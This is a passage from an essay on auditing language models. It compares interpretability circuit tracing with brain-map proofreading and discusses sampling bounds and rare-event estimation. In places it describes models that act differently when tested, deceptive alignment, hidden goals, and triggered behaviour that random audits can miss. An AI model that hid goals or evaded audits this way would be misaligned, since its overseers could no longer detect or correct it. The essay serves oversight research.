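*ConnectomeBench2* (2026) gathered 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders from maps of mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, and trained a single network on both the microscope images and the three-dimensional shapes. The network reached human-level accuracy at correcting false splits and identifying false merges. Its confidence was also a good guide to its accuracy, as long as new cases resembled its training data.

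*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used part of this collection to compare general models with trained ones. The scores below average a model's accuracy on the "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Splits, mouse | Merges, mouse | Splits, fly | Merges, fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, four examples | 76% | 68% | 66% | 62% |
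| GPT-5.6 Sol, four examples | 74% | 66% | 74% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 93% | 85% | 87% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small image network, fine-tuned | 95% | 86% | 90% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B performed close to chance on most of these tasks. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled sites per species and task, it outperformed two far more capable general models. In this comparison, training on a few thousand expert decisions helped more than general ability, though stronger general models have come out since.

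### What could a circuit audit borrow?

Connectomics has so much training data because its editing tools save every change. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports 1,046,656 edits in the MICrONS release alone, and each one records what the software produced and how a person changed it. Projects also reuse one another's work. For example, the network that segmented Eyewire II was trained on public data from MICrONS.

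The interpretability studies described so far had far fewer checked explanations. Patel and colleagues had 15 human-annotated graphs, Haklay and colleagues had six published circuits, and Khan and colleagues had 84 known answers from small artificial transformers.

A larger collection need not take much labor. At one minute each, 40,000 decisions, as many as Autoproof was trained on, would take 667 hours, or a third of a person-year, and 716,485 would take six person-years. If a program trained on those decisions could rank labels as well as Autoproof ranks joins, and mistakes were about as common, people could find 90% of the mistakes in a dictionary of 30 million features by checking a fifth of the labels. At a minute each, that would take 50 person-years, compared with 250 to check them all.

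A minute may not be enough to judge a feature correctly. Two neuron fragments either belong to the same cell or don't, and a few images usually show which. Checking a label against ten passages is a similarly small task, but Ameisen and colleagues' mistaken label, "sums ending in 5", fitted all the ordinary passages they had seen. A hundred volunteers reading those passages would probably have approved it too, since none of them would have seen the evidence against it. Grouping features is even harder to decide by vote, because the right grouping depends on the question being asked. A feature for Texan law belongs with other Texas features when the model is naming a state capital, but perhaps not when it is giving legal advice.

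The public has labelled model components on a small scale. Neuronpedia, the site that now hosts attribution graphs, started in 2023 as a game in which volunteers wrote explanations of neurons in GPT-2 small and voted on them. AI models can now draft explanations very cheaply, so volunteers would be more useful for checking them. If checking a label took as much effort as one action in the original Eyewire, that community's 3.7 million actions would cover only 12% of a 30-million-feature dictionary, or 2.5% if five people checked each label.

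Experiments on the model could supply corrections faster than a crowd. Khan and colleagues' agent already revises an explanation when an experiment refutes it. Saving the rejected explanation, the test that refuted it and the revision would produce a record much like a proofreader's edit. Like a barcode, the test also adds evidence that the original passages don't contain. People could then focus on cases where the experiments, the AI label and an expert's judgement disagree, much as Eyewire II's experts did with cell types.

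A program trained on these corrections would also have to work on the next model, which has a new dictionary. Connectomics offers some encouragement. Li and colleagues took models trained only on mouse and fly tissue and tested them on human and zebrafish tissue. The best fine-tuned language model still identified 77% and 83% of merge cases correctly, compared with 67% and 75% for the best small image network. The two kinds of model did about equally well on false splits. *ConnectomeBench2* also found that a measure of how far new data differed from the training data could predict where accuracy would fall. An auditor could use a similar measure to decide which of a new model's features people should check first.

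## How far does the comparison between brains and models hold?

In connectomics, software that traces neurons has reduced the need for human labour. Whether software can do the same for circuit audits depends on how similar the two jobs are. An auditor with access to a model's weights can read its wiring directly and without errors. But the auditor has to decide what counts as a part, which in a brain is mostly determined by the cell membrane.

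### What is easier in a model

A brain's wiring has to be reconstructed from images of slices, and segmenting those images can wrongly merge two neurons into one. A model's raw weights can be read directly, so they contain no such errors. Even the best fly maps have large gaps. In the map of a male fly's nervous system, software found about 81% of the synapses, and about 18% of those it reported were false. Only 40.1% of the connections link two proofread neurons, according to Berg and colleagues. An image of a synapse also often doesn't show how strong the synapse is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, while a model's weight has an exact size and sign.

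Activity is also easier to record in models than in brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half of the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, and they are usually too slow to follow each signal. A developer with enough storage can save every number a model computes.

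Experiments on a model are also easy to repeat. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated worm neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they covered 66% of the possible pairs of neurons in the head. The same stimulus often had different effects in different trials and animals. By contrast, an auditor can run one prompt on identical copies of a model thousands of times, changing one thing each time.

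The weights don't settle everything, though, because attention changes which connections matter from one prompt to the next.

### What is harder in a model

If two proofreaders disagree about whether two fragments belong to the same neuron, a sharper image or a protein barcode might show which of them is right. Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, so no such evidence can settle whether "Texas" and "Texan law" are one feature or two.

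The features in a dictionary depend partly on the dictionary's size and on chance in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same model with the same data, changing only the random starting values. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared with different starting values. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger dictionaries had features that smaller ones lacked, such as features for specific chemical elements.

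This weakens the case for using human corrections as training data, as connectomics does. A corrected join between two fragments records a fact about a brain, but a corrected feature label describes only one dictionary, and another training run may not produce that feature.

The unstable features may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained dictionary. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. As groups, they also reflected structure that recurred across dictionaries, though each dictionary divided it into different features. An auditor could therefore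 start with the stable features, but would risk neglecting rare features, where a hidden goal may appear.

Neuroscientists met a similar problem when they sorted cells into types. Although each cell has a boundary, deciding which cells belong to the same type takes judgement. Most of the types in the hemibrain dataset came from one half of one fly's brain. Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, looked for 5,235 of these types in FlyWire, a map of a second fly's brain. They found 56% unambiguously and another 13% after merging or splitting types, but could not reliably find the remaining 32%. Many of the groupings did not hold up in the second fly, even though an estimated 99% of the individual hemibrain neurons had a counterpart there of very similar shape.

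They responded by changing the definition so that a set of neurons counts as a type only if it matches a set in a different brain more closely than it matches other neurons in its own. Auditors could similarly accept a feature only if it recurs in independently trained dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues measure this recurrence. The rule would give auditors a standard for judging whether corrections are right, but it would require training at least two dictionaries per model.

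Models pose one more difficulty that brain tissue doesn't: a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it.

### A complete map is not an explanation

Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the *C. elegans* nervous system since 1986 but still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour. Jain and Lichtman nonetheless credit the research programme that produced the map with landmark discoveries about how the worm's cells develop and die.

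Randi and colleagues built a simulation from the wiring diagram, used it to predict how each neuron would respond when they stimulated another, and compared the predictions with their recordings. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger real one. But across all pairs the predictions had an $R^2$ below zero, which means they were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. Adjusting the strength and sign of the wired connections to fit the recordings improved the predictions, but they still matched the recordings poorly. One reason is that neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they have no synapse with. There has been some progress since. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of a core set of neurons involved in forward and backward movement.

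Much of what makes the worm hard to understand doesn't apply to a language model, which has no hidden chemistry. A computer chip is a closer comparison, because engineers know its complete design. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Their simulation covered all 3,510 transistors and gave the voltage on every wire. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours and applied standard methods from neuroscience.

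An algorithm that grouped the chip's transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording then removed each transistor in turn. Of these removals, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game from starting, and the other 385 affected some games but not others. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of those 385 transistors a "Donkey Kong transistor", because they carry out simple functions, such as adding two bits, that a particular game happens to need.

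An engineer explains the chip in levels. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers through an adder, which is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The neuroscience methods did not recover this hierarchy, even with perfect data.

Circuit researchers also switch parts off and see what breaks, so they can make the same mistake. But auditors can run better experiments. Jonas and Kording used only whole games, and they think they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have isolated a single operation. An auditor can write two prompts that differ in one word, or replace Texas features with California features and predict the new answer.

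### What a wiring diagram can predict

Defenders of connectomics can point to predictions that came true. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used FlyWire's map to simulate 127,400 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, weighted by the number of synapses, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to set whether its connections excite or inhibit other neurons. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse.

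The researchers used the simulation to predict which of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis (its feeding tube) when activated, then activated the same types in real flies with light. Ten of the 11 types predicted to cause extension did so, as did four of the other 95. That is 95% accuracy, but always predicting "no" would have scored 87%, so the 10 correct predictions out of 11 are more impressive. The connection strengths also mattered. With the real strengths, activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons always activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, but this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations when the researchers shuffled the strengths.

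In a separate comparison with earlier experiments, the simulation failed for a cell type that seems to depend on signalling molecules missing from the map. But the researchers didn't have to explain the whole fly brain to get useful predictions about feeding. They asked a narrow question about a circuit with known inputs and outputs.

Meeting Jain and Lichtman's standard of simulation and prediction means less for a language model than for a brain, because anyone with the model's weights can already meet it perfectly by running the model. An auditor needs an explanation that is short enough for a person to check and that predicts what the model will do on prompts nobody has run.

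### Reusing labels between brains

Fly brains are alike enough that one map helps researchers label the next. Dorkenwald and colleagues explain that researchers started from the hemibrain's cell types when they labelled FlyWire's central brain. The labels have become more reliable with each map. In matching the hemibrain to FlyWire, researchers had to revise or give up more than 44% of the types. When Berg and colleagues later mapped the male fly, they matched 97.5% of its neurons to earlier maps and revised the labels of about 4% of FlyWire's neurons.

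Reusing existing labels saved labelling work on the male fly but little of the tracing, and proofreading the fly's wiring still took 44 person-years. A model's wiring needs no proofreading, and labelling accounts for much of the human work, so reusing labels could save a larger share of the total.

Connections are less consistent from one brain to another than cell types are. Schlegel and colleagues found that 53% of the connections between types in the hemibrain also appeared in FlyWire, and that connections with more than ten synapses reappeared over 90% of the time. Berg and colleagues found neurons that have the same shape in males and females but connect to different partners, so a cell-type label can stay correct while the circuit around it changes.

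### Do circuits carry over between models?

Circuit studies usually examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models develop, points out that we typically don't know whether a circuit found in GPT-2 small also exists in GPT-2 medium.

An early study of this question was encouraging. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They traced circuits for four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. For one task, choosing between Mary and John, they also checked whether the algorithm stayed the same.

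Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm stayed mostly the same during training, even as the heads carrying it out changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such jobs, and performance held steady. The larger models used a similar algorithm, although their circuits tended to have more parts. An auditor's note that "the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one" would have stayed true during training, while a note that "this head copies names" would have gone out of date. Tigges and colleagues warn that the algorithm may not be as consistent on harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of solutions. The models they studied also shared an architecture and training data.

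Results from a more varied set of models are less encouraging. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) covers twelve combinations of task and model from two families of architecture. The researchers looked for heads with a suspected attention pattern, then switched them off to see whether they mattered. The procedure worked every time, but the kind of head that was the main cause differed in every combination. All three models with about a billion parameters chose the right name almost 100% of the time, even though their circuits differed. The paper recommends reusing the method on each new model but finding the circuit from scratch.

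Even within one model, circuits made of smaller parts carry over less from one input to another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits that a model uses on different inputs for the same task. Circuits made of whole components had a median reuse of 88.6%, while circuits made of neurons had 3.9%, although the neurons still mattered for the behaviour. An auditor who works with neurons can keep the neurons' labels from one prompt to the next but will usually have to trace the circuit again.

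Software can also learn to translate between models. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, start with a list $s$ of how important each head and MLP is to a task in a small model. They learn a matrix $W$ that converts it into predicted importance scores for a larger model:

$$\hat{s}_{\text{large}}=s_{\text{small}}\,W$$

$W$ is trained on several tasks so that keeping the parts with high scores preserves the larger model's output. In transfer from Llama 3's 1-billion-parameter model to its 3-billion-parameter one, circuits predicted for a task left out of training averaged 0.44 for faithfulness, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for random ones. The direct method was evidently not a very strong baseline. Transfer got worse as the difference in size grew, and was much worse for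 Qwen 2.5. The method also finds only which parts matter, so a person or an AI agent still has to work out what they do.

### Comparing models to find what changed

An auditor may not need a full account of each new model if software can show what changed. This is the idea behind model diffing, which compares the internals of two models much as programmers review the edits to a program instead of rereading all of it. One tool for the job is a crosscoder, a dictionary that researchers train on two models at once. Each feature $i$ has one output vector for model A and another for model B, and their relative length indicates which model uses the feature:

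$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{A}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{A}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{B}\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means only A uses it, a value near 0 means only B uses it, and a value near 0.5 means they share it.

Researchers first used crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended them to models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Because ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, the researchers reserved some features for each model. Without specifying what to look for, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature made the model censor sensitive topics, and weakening it stopped the censorship.

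In an artificial test with known answers, the new design found more of the real differences but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because missing a feature is worse in a safety audit than flagging too many. A larger problem is that their crosscoders cover only the middle layer of each model. They show which features differ but not how features connect, so the comparison could miss a familiar feature that has become part of a new circuit.

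### What reuse would do to the cost of a release

Some of the computing used to train a smaller model's dictionary can be reused for a larger model. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a linear translation between the internal activity of two such models. The translated dictionary performed poorly on its own, but starting from it when training the larger model's dictionary reduced the computing needed to reach a high level of accuracy by 30% to 50%. They tested this on small Pythia and GPT-2 models, with simpler dictionaries than a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). If the same reduction held for the Kimi K2 dictionary estimated earlier, training it would take between 1.2 and 1.6 million H100-hours instead of 2.3 million.

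A crosscoder adds to the compute because it needs four vectors per feature, two for each model. By the same rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, training one with 100 million features on 30 billion tokens to compare two models of K2's width would take about 290,000 H100-hours.

The saving in human labour depends on how many labels need redoing. The table assumes a dictionary of 30 million features and one minute to redo a label. Its other rates come from the comparisons above, which counted different things (features, cell types and neurons), so it gives only a rough range.

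| If labels carry over as well as between | Labels to redo | Person-years | People needed for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no reuse) | 100% | 250 | 1,000 |
| Two dictionaries for the same model | 70% | 175 | 700 |
| The hemibrain and FlyWire | 44% | 110 | 440 |
| FlyWire and the male fly | 4% | 10 | 40 |

Starting from the old dictionary might also preserve more labels, since Chen and colleagues found that features trained this way stayed closer to their starting directions. This would probably work best for minor updates, since Shao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms instead of replacing them.

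Even in the best row, someone has to confirm that the other 96% of labels still apply. At five seconds each, that would take 20 person-years, twice as long as redoing the 4%. Software could do most of the matching, but it would copy mistakes along with correct labels. Researchers did not learn that a third of the hemibrain's cell types were unreliable until they tried to find them in a second brain.

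## What can a sample of circuits establish, and what can it miss?

An auditor who can't explain a whole model can still trace circuits on a random sample of prompts and look for faults, meaning any mechanisms the auditor judges unacceptable, such as a hidden goal that influences an answer. If the sample contains no faults, the auditor can use a short calculation to put an upper limit on how common faults can be.

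### The rule of three

Suppose that a fault affects a fraction $p$ of a model's uses, and that an auditor traces $n$ of those uses, chosen at random and independently. Each one is free of faults with probability $1-p$, so the whole sample is clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact form:

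$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. Taking logarithms then gives $np\approx-\ln 0.05\approx 3$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug developers use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. Regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The table applies the rule to circuits, assuming three hours per graph.

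| Fault rate to rule out | Clean graphs needed | Hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 900 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 45 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 9 million | 4,500 |

Two people could read 300 graphs in the three months or so between major releases. Ruling out a one-in-a-million fault in that time would take 18,000 people.

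The number of graphs needed for a given bound on the fault rate doesn't depend on the size of the model. A clean sample of 300 gives the same bound for Kimi K3 as for GPT-2 small, so a sampling audit can keep pace with growing models as long as each graph takes no longer to read. But the bound an auditor needs depends on how much people use the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models receive billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a fault rate of 1% means 10 million faults a day, and a rate of one in a million still means 1,000.

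AI readers would make the larger samples affordable. At the 60 cents per graph that Patel and colleagues paid, annotating 3 million graphs would cost about $1.8 million, though graphs of a frontier model would probably cost more. Building the graphs for 100-token prompts to Kimi K2 would take 250,000 H100-hours, which adds $500,000 at $2 an hour.

The bound then covers only faults that the AI reader can recognise. If the reader notices a share $s$ of faults, a clean sample of $n$ graphs gives a bound of $3/(sn)$, so missing half the faults doubles the bound. For a kind of fault that the reader never recognises, no number of graphs gives any bound. For medical trials that report no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

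An auditor looking only for harmful answers doesn't need graphs, because grading 3 million answers takes much less work than tracing them. Graphs are worth the extra work when an answer looks acceptable but the mechanism behind it doesn't.

### Why real samples prove less

The rule assumes that the auditor can judge every case in the sample. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues could make good sense of only about a quarter of their prompts. Suppose that an auditor traces 1,200 prompts, understands 300 of the graphs and finds no fault in those. The overall fault rate is

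$$p=0.25\,p_{\text{legible}}+0.75\,p_{\text{illegible}}$$

The clean graphs limit $p_{\text{legible}}$ to 1% but put no limit on $p_{\text{illegible}}$, so the overall rate could in principle be as high as 75%. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries to illustrate the problem. If 99% of a city's residents report that they had none, burglary there is at least rare, but the same report from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

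If faults were equally common in legible and illegible graphs, the bound would still be 1%, but reaching it would take four times the work. There is little reason to expect equal rates, because prompts written to get around safeguards can be especially hard to trace, like the scrambled request that Haiku refused. Newer methods that trace attention have probably made more graphs legible, but those that remain illegible would still be a biased sample.

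Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a clean result from their own method would justify only "a very modest update" in a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a model is safe. For example, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the audit has a 30% chance of finding such a mechanism if one exists. A clean result lowers the 10% only to about 7%.

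The sample also has to come from the uses that the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. Developers can take prompts from a beta test, but people's use of a model changes over time. An auditor who tests only one wording of a request can also badly underestimate the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to the original wording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst rewording, the chance was 19%.

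Cases from the same conversation also aren't independent. Three hundred graphs of neighbouring tokens in one answer may provide little more evidence than one graph.

Any random sample can miss a behaviour that is triggered deliberately. A model might misbehave only after one particular sequence of three tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion such sequences. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses a harder case, deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only there. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. The auditor would then have to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by random sampling.

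### Choosing the sample better

Random samples consist mostly of ordinary uses. Suppose that requests for medical advice make up 1% of a model's use. A random sample of 300 prompts would contain about three of them. If the auditor instead takes all 300 prompts from that category and finds no faults, the fault rate within it is probably below 1%, so faults in medical advice affect less than 0.01% of all use. Establishing the same limit with a random sample would take 30,000 prompts. But the targeted sample provides no evidence about the other 99% of uses.

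A stratified sample draws separately from each category, and the rule of three works within each one. But each category's bound has its own chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all the bounds at once, an auditor with 20 categories can allow each bound only a 0.25% chance of error. This replaces the 3 in the rule with a 6, so each category needs 600 graphs for a bound of 1%. The whole audit would then take 12,000 graphs, or 18 person-years.

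The auditor can also pick risky prompts more often than users send them and correct for this afterwards. This is importance sampling. If users send prompt $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and the auditor picks it with probability $Q(x)$, the estimated fault rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is 1 if prompt $i$ shows a fault and 0 otherwise. A fault on a prompt that the auditor picked 100 times too often counts as a hundredth of a fault. The estimate is right on average as long as the auditor gives every faulty prompt some chance of selection. It needs far fewer cases than random sampling if the auditor has guessed well where the faults are.

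An auditor can also sample components instead of prompts. If the dictionary has learned a feature that serves a hidden goal, the feature is there to be found even if no test prompt activates it. But random selection is a poor way to find a few bad features among 30 million. If 100 features served the goal, an auditor would have to inspect 3% of the dictionary for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take 7.4 person-years at one minute per feature. If only ten did, the same chance would require 65 person-years.

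Lindsey and colleagues suggest searching more selectively, by inspecting everything that a model has tied to the format of a conversation between a user and the assistant. In their model with a hidden goal, the features for reward-model biases received direct input from features that respond to this format. Such a search might reveal a model's most ingrained characteristics, but a goal that becomes active only after a trigger would be much harder to find this way.

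### Estimating events too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of very rare outputs. They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, and fed them random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was a particular token receiving the highest logit. To learn the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, which is too few for random sampling to find most of these events even once.

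Two of the methods used importance sampling, and used the model's gradients to guide the search towards inputs that produce the token. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. The importance sampling methods were the most accurate, and both approaches beat random sampling.

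An auditor couldn't have reproduced these scores in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no examples and estimated a probability of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

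Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of simulated internal states, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the population passes each of nine stages, the estimate is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. These estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from token to token, and quadratic logit decomposition did better on measures that penalise underestimates heavily. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer quadratic logit decomposition, since a false alarm creates some extra work while a false zero can be mistaken for evidence of safety.

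These results concern single tokens in tiny models. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance that chat models, the largest with at least 8 billion parameters, would give a harmful answer to a fixed request. They added a vector to a model's internal activity that made harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Testing only the most likely answer to each request would have missed many such risks. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answers were harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but after 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. The method needs access to the weights and relies on an AI judge to recognise harm.

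Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test set to the riskiest that a larger number of users would send. They measure the probability $q$ that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, and fit a straight line to the ten riskiest prompts:

$$-\ln(-\ln q_n)\approx a\ln n+b$$

Here $q_n$ is the probability for the riskiest of $n$ prompts, and $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, and that risk rises smoothly from the test set to the worst cases. A behaviour that needs an exact trigger might not show up at all in the ten riskiest prompts.

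Forecasts and rare-output estimates describe a model's outputs, not the computation that produces them. They can still help circuit auditors choose which prompts to trace, such as the rewordings with the highest estimated risk.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their study, hopes to use a model's internal structure to estimate such probabilities directly. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, and an auditor who knows this structure can estimate it from about 3 million samples instead of a billion billion. But if the conditions tend to occur together, the estimate could be too low by a factor of up to a trillion, so the auditor has to establish that they are independent.

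In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed that the idea can work in a simple case. Their algorithm calculates the approximate distribution of activity in each layer from the weights, without running any inputs. It beat random sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. The networks were untrained, with random weights and no attention. Extending the method to a trained language model would require an account of the model's structure. ARC thinks this account might be as large as the model and incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would read it instead.

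### How connectomics certifies an unfinished map

Brain maps are incomplete too, but their makers can state how accurate they are. Dorkenwald and colleagues had proofreaders recheck 826 neurons from the central part of the FlyWire brain, about 0.6% of all the neurons in the map. They compared the old and new versions by volume and found an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 99.2%. Since the second round used the same images, it could have repeated mistakes that the images make likely. An earlier check against light-microscope reconstructions of well-known neurons provided more independent evidence.

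A map of neurons can be accurate by volume and still miss many of the connections between them. Proofread neurons contain 93.7% of the sending sites that software detected, but only 44.7% of the receiving sites. Most receiving sites are on the thin twigs that proofreaders often left unattached. As a result, about 42% of the detected synapses have a proofread neuron at both ends.

FlyWire's researchers limit their claims by applying a threshold of five synapses per connection. Strong connections are easier to detect, and they are also more likely to matter physiologically and to recur in other flies. If each synapse had an independent 42% chance of being in the map, a connection with 20 real synapses would reach the threshold 96% of the time, one with ten about 40% of the time, and one with five only 1% of the time. In practice the losses aren't independent, because a missing twig removes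 several synapses at once.

An audit team could run the same kind of check by having a second team annotate 826 random graphs from scratch, which would take 1.2 person-years at three hours per graph. Borrowing the threshold would be riskier, because a rule that ignores weak influences might remove the evidence an auditor needs. In the model that recommended chocolate for soup, the features for the hidden goal contributed only weakly to that answer.

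### When can an auditor stop?

Martinez and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop proofreading a wiring diagram of neurons. They rebuilt the diagram of a zebrafish spinal cord at 11 points in its editing history and each time calculated 15 measures of its overall shape, including the number of disconnected pieces and how unevenly connections are distributed among neurons. Some of the measures levelled off as proofreading continued. The researchers fitted curves to these and calculated how many edits each would need to reach 99% of its projected final value.

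Six of the 15 measures converged, after an average of about 71,000 edits. The researchers recommend 89,000, one standard deviation higher, as the safer target. Reaching these targets would take another 2,200 to 4,100 hours at the pace of the first 50,000 edits. On the hemibrain, where proofreading had officially finished after 1.7 million edits, 12 measures converged and together indicated that the map was more than 95% complete.

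The forecast is useful for planning but has weaknesses. Its average leaves out the nine zebrafish measures that had not converged, which may make the map look closer to finished than it is. The forecast also became stable only after about 56% of the necessary edits for the zebrafish and 70% of the recorded edits for the hemibrain. Overall measures can also stabilize long before the details are correct. The zebrafish measures had reached at least 85% of their final values when fewer than 20% of the synapses had a fully proofread cell at both ends. Martinez and colleagues recommend further proofreading of the parts that matter for a particular scientific question.

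An auditor could try something similar with attribution graphs by tracing prompts in batches and recalculating the average completeness score or path length after each batch. Once the averages stopped changing, more graphs would add little to the general picture of the model. However, proofreading brings a map closer to one fixed wiring diagram, while each attribution graph describes a different prompt. The average over random prompts will settle whether or not the model has a rare fault.

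Suppose a dangerous mechanism operates on one prompt in a million. After 10,000 graphs, there is a 1% chance that the auditor has seen it at least once. Since completeness lies between 0 and 1, the mechanism can change the model's true average completeness by at most 0.000001. Models with and without the mechanism would produce practically the same curve.

Counting new mechanisms would be more informative than watching averages. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of mechanisms seen exactly once by the number of graphs to estimate how often a new prompt will involve an unseen mechanism. If 50 mechanisms had appeared once in 10,000 graphs, the estimate would be about 0.5% of future prompts. The auditor would have to decide which graphs show the same mechanism, which is difficult because dictionaries split general ideas into many narrow features. Even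 if the next 10,000 graphs contained nothing new, unseen mechanisms could still occur on up to 3 prompts in 10,000 by the rule of three, or 300,000 a day for a model that receives a billion prompts daily.

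## What do audits of frontier models do in practice?

In the cases Anthropic has published, auditors usually began with a transcript in which a model had done something odd, then looked inside the model for the reason. They didn't trace a random sample of prompts. Circuit tracing was one of several tools they used, and often not the main one.

### Circuits in audits before release

Developers publish the results of their tests on a new model in a report called a system card. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported experimenting with several interpretability methods as part of its alignment assessment. These methods included attribution graphs, features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity.

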